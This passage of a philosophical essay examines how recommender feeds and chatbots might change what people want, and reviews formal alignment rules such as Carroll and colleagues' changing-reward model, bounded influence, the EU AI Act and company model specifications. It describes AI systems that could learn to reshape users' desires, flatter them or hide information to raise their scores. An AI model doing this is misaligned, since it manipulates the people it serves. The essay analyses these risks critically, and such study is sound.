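Regret is an uncertain sign of whether a desire was authentic. A man whose ex-girlfriend blocks him may regret a message that said exactly what he meant. And if a chatbot thoroughly changed a woman's values, she would, like Beth, have nothing to regret. The method is therefore worst at detecting thorough changes in values, which worry philosophers most. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people can lose themselves in a relationship and notice only years later.

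People's approval is no better as a test. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got above-average approval, but those with signs that a value judgment or action had actually been distorted got below-average approval.

*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) argues more narrowly that relying on AI for decisions in one field can shift a person's values in that field inauthentically without changing her values elsewhere. Much of the evidence it reviews concerns skills rather than values. In one study, students gave worse feedback on each other's work after researchers took away an AI tool that had been prompting them, but they may have wanted to give good feedback just as much as before.

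Sharma and colleagues cite a result that bears more directly on desire. Cheng and colleagues found that people who discussed a real conflict with a flattering AI became less willing to repair it. These people may have wanted reconciliation less, or they may have wanted it as much as ever but become convinced that the other person should apologize first.

### What would show a lasting change in desire

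None of these studies shows that an AI system lastingly changed what people want. They measured behaviour, attitudes, momentary feelings, stated preferences about content, or signs of regret. Because they didn't measure lasting changes in desire, they leave open whether feeds and chatbots cause such changes.

A better study would begin before people used the system. Researchers could ask volunteers how much they want various things and which of those wants they are glad to have, and let them make some real choices, such as between a good watch and its price in cash. They could then pick a few topics at random for each person and have the feed show more of them for a year. Comparing the average desires of users and non-users wouldn't be enough, because a feed may push one person towards watches and another towards guitars.

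The researchers would then have to take the feed away for several months, so that they didn't mistake a passing mood for a desire. They would also give everyone the same facts about prices and resale. If people whose extra topics had included watches still chose the watch more often, the feed would have changed a desire, and probably not just by giving them a false belief. Asking people again which desires they are glad to have would show whether their second-order desires had changed too.

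Asking people what they want might create desires, since some people first consider whether they want a watch when they read about one in a questionnaire. To check for this, researchers could have a second group skip the opening questions. For chatbots, they could build on the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which have random assignment, a measurement beforehand and a long delay. The new experiments would need many conversations per person instead of one, and questions about what people want for themselves.

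The cellist's case suggests that even a large and lasting effect wouldn't show that the new desires were alien. At the end of the study, the researchers could apply Colburn's test by telling each person which topics were added and asking again. Some people would probably keep the watch even though they were annoyed.

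## Rules for AI influence that do not assume one lasting self

Even a designer who knew exactly how feeds change desires would still have to decide whether a feed should serve the desires users had before it changed them, the ones they have now, or the ones they could come to have. Computer scientists have tried to state precise rules for this choice, and lawmakers and AI companies have written looser ones.

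### A model in which wants can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. An assistant trained with rewards for her future satisfaction may do best by soothing her worries about her health until she enjoys fast food without guilt. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though she would have been horrified at the start to know this would happen.

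Engineers often describe such problems with a Markov decision process, a model in which a system acts repeatedly and a fixed reward function gives each outcome a number. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change. Their model has five parts:

- *S* is the set of possible situations, such as which clip is on the screen.
- *A* is the set of actions open to the system, such as showing a watch clip next.
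- Θ (capital theta) is the set of states of mind that the user can be in. Each state, θ, includes everything that affects how he judges outcomes, so it covers beliefs and moods as well as desires.
- *R*θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the number that a user in state θ gives to a step in which the system takes action *a* in situation *s* and situation *s*′ follows.
- *T* gives the probability of each next situation and next state of mind, given the present ones and the system's action.

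Because *T* covers states of mind, the system's actions can change what the user wants. A policy, π, is a rule for choosing actions, and the horizon, *H*, is the number of steps taken into account.

In Carroll and colleagues' model, a user in one state of mind can also score what happens when he is in another. In one of their examples, Bob hates conspiracy theories, but if an AI system shows him some, he comes to believe them and wants more. Before he believes them, he gives being shown them a score of −100, even for later times when he might believe them. Once he believes them, he gives it +100. No policy is best by both sets of scores, and they call such a case normatively ambiguous. Even the model's full description of Bob doesn't determine which set of scores the system should follow.

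Nothing in the model has to stay the same throughout Bob's life. He is a series of states, each helping to cause the next, which is close to Vasubandhu's view of a person.

### Ten days of clips

A made-up example shows how much depends on which wants we use. A user values a day of essays at 5 points and a day of short clips at 1. The app can leave him alone and show him essays for ten days, or it can push him the evening before so that he values clips at 9 and essays at 0, then show him clips for ten days. The push itself earns no points.

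| Wants used for scoring | Push, then clips | No push, essays |
|---|---|---|
| The wants he holds on each day | 10 × 9 = 90 | 10 × 5 = 50 |
| His original wants | 10 × 1 = 10 | 10 × 5 = 50 |
| The wants that the push would give him | 10 × 9 = 90 | 10 × 0 = 0 |

Pushing wins 90 to 50 if the app scores each day by the wants he holds that day, but loses 10 to 50 if the app uses his original wants. A rule that pushing must be at least as good by every set of wants he holds along the way also forbids it, because it scores worse by the original set.

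The win by 90 to 50 also assumes that points from the two states of mind are worth the same, and Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers dispute whether such comparisons are possible. If the push mainly made the user more excitable, so that 9 of his new points were worth 4 of his old ones, pushing would lose 40 to 50.

Whether the system pushes the user also depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose the push takes three days, during which the user enjoys nothing. Pushing then earns 27 points over six days, compared with 30 for leaving him alone, but 36 over seven days, compared with 35. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases with two sets of wants and a change that can't be undone. If the user's long-run average score would be higher after the change, a system that maximizes satisfaction of the wants held at each moment will have a reason to cause it, provided it plans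 far enough ahead.

A system that optimizes only for the next step isn't always safer than one that plans further ahead. Clickbait gets a click now but makes people trust the feed less later, so the short-sighted system may show it when the other would not.

### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of which desires an AI system should serve. The last column shows how each answer applies to the illustration.

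| Notion | Wants used for scoring | Should the app push? |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the user holds at each step | Yes, 90 to 50 |
| Final reward | Those he holds at the end | Yes, 90 to 50 |
| Initial reward | Those he held at the start | No, 10 to 50 |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have held at each step if the system had done nothing | No, if he would have gone on preferring essays |
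| Constrained real-time reward | Those he holds at each step, but the system mustn't alter how they develop | No |
| Myopic reward | Those he holds now, counting only the next step | No reason to, since the gain comes later |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set he could come to hold | No |

A recommender system that learns from clicks over a long period roughly maximizes real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues compare maximizing final reward to training a chatbot on people's judgements of its replies, because people judge a reply after it has had a chance to influence them. Such training can reward a chatbot for flattery and for hiding information.

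Initial reward can lock people in, although it looks safer. If the designer first measured the user's wants the day after the push, the app would keep him on clips even if he regained his taste for essays. Initial reward can also lead a system to change someone's wants. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An AI system judged by his initial wants should push him into that life and keep him there, even though he would be miserable.

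ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, and "UD" stands for "unambiguous desirability". A policy passes if, for every θ the user could reach,

EUθ(π) ≥ EUθ(π₀),

where EUθ is the expected total score by the wants in θ, and π₀ is the policy of doing nothing. The system then chooses a passing policy that can't be improved by one set of wants without doing worse by another.

Carroll and colleagues tried the eight notions on five toy examples, including Bob and Derek, and marked the results as desirable, undesirable or hard to assess. Only ParetoUD and constrained real-time reward never led to a result they marked undesirable, but these two mostly succeeded by having the system leave people alone. Carroll and colleagues say the marks are value judgements that readers may disagree with.

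ParetoUD is more cautious than it sounds, because it covers wants that the user could have but never will. Suppose one way of running an app would help the smoker quit, and another would make the smoker delighted to smoke. Judged by the wants the smoker would have in the second case, helping them quit is worse than doing nothing, so under ParetoUD the app may not help. It is hard to see why wants that nobody will ever have should rule out that help.

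### The same numbers for music lessons

Now suppose a schoolgirl values a day of football at 5 and a day of playing the cello at 1. Lessons would make her value the cello at 9 and football at 0. The calculations are the same as for the app, so each of the eight notions gives the same answer in both cases. The school should give her lessons and the app should push clips if judged by real-time reward. Both are wrong if judged by original wants or by ParetoUD. Yet many people would approve of the lessons and object to the push.

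Carroll and colleagues make this point with Diana, who is lying on the sofa scrolling through bad news. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants more. They give Diana the same numbers as Bob, so no formula that uses only these numbers can conclude both that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the other system should leave Bob alone.

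So these rules choose which temporary set of wants has authority. They can't distinguish teaching from manipulation without facts about the process.

A defender could say that we should add those facts to the model. The situation *s* could record whether the teacher explained what the lessons were for, or whether the app hid what it was doing. Carroll and colleagues also suggest letting people score the change from one set of wants to another, which their model doesn't do directly. Both additions would help. But someone would have to decide which facts about the process matter, and that is the subject of historical accounts of authenticity. And if the user scores the change himself, a manipulator could implant approval of it, as in Beth's case.

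*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) raises the same difficulty about people whose moral judgements shift while an AI system is learning from them. It suggests that designers may want to follow the preferences people have when they deliberate over all the available information, and ignore some other changes. To do this, designers have to understand the mechanism behind each change.

Sharma and colleagues used such a rule when they had models classify Claude conversations. They told the models not to count a change of values as distortion if the user reflects on the AI's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view authentically represents her values. The first two conditions concern how the user's values changed, and a transcript may contain some evidence of them. The third is a form of endorsement, which a manipulator could also implant.

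Other researchers have extended the model to whole populations. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a personalized assistant aims to satisfy the preferences it currently infers, so it can miss changes in the user or in society. The paper studies how the strength of alignment interacts with changing conditions, differences between people, and who is connected to whom. Alignment here means fitting what people want, so a population version still needs a way to distinguish a society that has learned something from one that has been misled.

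### Limiting how far a system moves someone

A rule could limit how much an AI system changes people's wants, instead of identifying the right set of wants. Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose such a rule, which they call bounded influence, in the workshop paper *Constructive Alignment*. They think AI systems can't avoid shaping what people want, and their concern is large or rapid shifts, especially those that leave people worse off.

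Their rule compares the user's wants under the system's policy, π, with his wants under a baseline policy, π₀. Unlike in Carroll and colleagues' model, the baseline need not be doing nothing. At each step *t*, the rule measures

Δ(*t*) = *d*(average θ at *t* under π, average θ at *t* under π₀),

where *d* is some way of measuring the distance between two sets of wants. The system must keep to two limits:

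- At every step, Δ(*t*) must be no more than a maximum, δ.
- Over the whole period, the sum of all the Δ(*t*) must be no more than a budget, *B*.

In the illustration, suppose the baseline leaves the user's wants as they were, and we measure distance by adding the changes in his two values. The push moves essays from 5 to 0 and clips from 1 to 9, so the distance is 5 + 8 = 13. It stays at 13 for ten days, for a total of 130. If the limits were 2 at any step and 50 in total, the push would exceed both.

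Kanwal and Tran's first limit restricts how far the user may be from the baseline at any time, although they present it as a limit on speed. Suppose the app moved him by 1.3 points a day. On the second day he would be 2.6 points from the baseline and break the limit, even though he never changed by more than 2 points in a day. After ten days his daily distances would total 71.5, which also exceeds the budget. To limit speed alone, the rule would have to cap how much the distance can grow from one step to the next.

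The budget also counts a lasting change more than once. If the girl's lessons give her a love of music that she wouldn't otherwise have had, the budget counts her distance from the baseline again every day she keeps it. Over a long enough period, the total would exceed any fixed budget, even if nobody influenced her further. Averaging can instead undercount a change. An app that was equally likely to make someone love clips or loathe them could leave his average wants close to the baseline, although it was certain to change him a lot.

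The rule somewhat resembles Pugh and colleagues' idea that people can authentically replace their values a few at a time. But their concern is whether a person can understand each change in terms of what she already values, and the size of a change doesn't measure that. Scrooge changes enormously in one night for reasons he understands, while a patient manipulator might stay within the rule's limits for years. Bounded influence is better understood as a safety margin than as a test of authenticity, because it reduces the harm done by a mistake about someone's values. It requires a series of wants that belong to one user, but not a persisting self.

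Kanwal and Tran add four other requirements, some of which resemble philosophical tests more closely:

- A system shouldn't cause too much conflict between a person's momentary wants, goals, commitments and values. This is a structural requirement.
- The person should be able to approve, at the end of the period, of how things went. This is a form of endorsement, and Beth could meet it.
- A system shouldn't increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape her wants. Defenders of insight would welcome this.
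- When a system is unsure what someone wants, it should protect her ability to shape her own future, including what she comes to want. This is close to Mele's concern with whether she can still shed a value.

A system could reduce the smoker's inner conflict by removing the wish to quit, so the first requirement would be dangerous by itself. The other requirements might prevent this, but Kanwal and Tran, who describe the rule as a sketch, don't specify the distances and limits and haven't tested it on real users.

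### Compared with what?

Bounded influence and most of the cautious rules in Carroll and colleagues' comparison need a baseline. For the man who wants a wristwatch, it could be what he would have wanted without the app, though he might then have used another app or spent his evenings with a brother who collects watches. It could also be what he would have wanted if the app had shown its clips in the order people uploaded them. The desire might look like something the feed did to him under one baseline and like his own taste under another.

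Doing nothing isn't always possible, because a feed has to show something. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, because a site that ranked items by users' votes might show it by default. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

Kanwal and Tran say that what a person would want without intervention is a poor baseline when those wants reflect addiction, discrimination or violence. If the smoker would otherwise keep craving cigarettes, a program that weakens the craving moves the smoker away from the baseline and uses up the budget. For education, they suggest comparing a system with a human tutor. That seems sensible, but it assumes we already approve of how tutors influence children.

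The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that some nudging is inevitable, which might suggest that there is never a neutral baseline. Nudges change what people choose without changing their options. An employer who offers a pension, for example, has to enrol staff by default, leave them out by default, or make them choose. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, replies that many choices come out much the same however the options are presented. If that is also true of a feed, its designers could try several reasonable baselines. If a man wants a watch but would not have come to want it under any of them, the feed has probably influenced him. If he would have wanted it under half of them, the baselines don't settle the matter, and the designers need to look at how the feed influenced him.

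### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act, a law passed in 2024, bans some uses of AI outright. Article 5(1)(a) concerns manipulation, and it applies only if three things are true:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, which work below a person's awareness, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
- The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
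- This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The first condition concerns the process, and the second resembles Mele's worry about influences that bypass a person's capacities for control. The ban on subliminal techniques also covers some of the influences that interest Colburn, but it can apply even if the person would keep the desire after learning its cause. The third condition fits the view that we should ask whether an influence does good or harm.

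The clause is therefore narrower than any of these philosophical tests. If an AI system had flashed the advertisements that made Tom want an ice cream, Colburn would probably call the desire inauthentic, but an ice cream is unlikely to do Tom significant harm. Similarly, if a system implanted the wish to garden in the sleeping man, the company could argue under this law that he is happy gardening, though the intrusion might break other laws.

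The wristwatch case is harder. The man could run up serious debts, which might count as significant harm. But he can see that he is watching clips about watches, and nobody at the company meant him to want one. The law covers unintended effects on behaviour, but the technique must still be subliminal or purposefully manipulative or deceptive. It isn't obvious how "purposefully" applies to software that learned on its own what keeps him watching.

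The law requires only a person who makes a decision and a claim about what that person would otherwise have decided. That claim is also a baseline, but it is easier to establish for a single decision than for everything the person would have come to want. The drawback is that a company could change people's wants for years without violating the clause, if no harmful decision could be traced to what it did.

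### What the companies tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. It tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypassing their rational agency. Claude may appeal to someone's emotions or self-interest only if the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should suspect that something has gone wrong. The document also treats reliance on Claude as more acceptable when the user would endorse it on reflection.

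These instructions combine several tests. The concern with bypassing someone's judgement is Mele's, and reflective endorsement is close to Christman's test. The advice about disclosure resembles Colburn's test, but he asks whether the user's desire could survive the truth, while Claude has to ask whether it would be willing to tell the truth. A chatbot that flattered a user could pass Claude's test by admitting that it flatters everyone, even if its flattery was the only reason the user wanted the watch.

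OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, states its main commitment more broadly. Its *Model Spec* (2025) says the company won't allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. This rules out obvious abuses, such as a campaign that writes a different misleading message for every voter. But someone who is unsure whether a persuasive message is manipulative can't settle the question from the word "manipulation" alone.

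Other commitments are more specific. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company will never intentionally use system messages, the background instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation, to compromise objectivity in its own products. The company also says it intends to optimize replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue. The second commitment raises the question of who decides what benefits the user. Both commitments cover only what the company intends, so they leave out flattery that a model learns by accident.

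An earlier, simpler rule was "Don't try to change anyone's mind", which the blogger thezvi lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* among the default behaviours in the 2024 version. Taken literally, it would prevent a chatbot from arguing with a man who thinks a watch is a safe investment for his rent money. Much like ParetoUD, the rule discourages both good and bad influence, so there is no need to distinguish them.

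None of these instructions requires a persisting self. A model can avoid deceiving someone today without knowing whether he is strictly the same person who opened the account. The standard of endorsement on reflection assumes no more about a lasting self than Christman's test does.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) partly tests whether models follow such instructions. A simulated user mentions an unusual value, such as caring about palindromes, and faces a choice in which honouring it means giving up money or some other ordinary benefit. The test checks whether the model accepts the value and helps, or steers the user towards the ordinary benefit. This measures whether a model respects the values someone states now, but not whether months of conversation would change those values or whether the change would be for the better.

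Rules about process also work poorly for gradual influence. Someone who checks a chatbot's replies one at a time could approve every reply even as the user's wants change greatly over a year. Bounded influence would help here, because a designer who noticed the change could investigate how it happened, even without knowing whether it was bad.

Koralus proposes the more demanding rule that AI systems should help people inquire for themselves, as Socrates did by asking questions. If they instead steer people towards supposedly good choices, he thinks the result will be "autocomplete for life". A chatbot that followed his rule might ask the man what he would do with the money if he didn't buy the watch, which is close to what his friend asked him. But a chatbot can also steer people by asking questions. If it asked only how he would feel when his colleagues noticed the watch, he would probably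 buy it.
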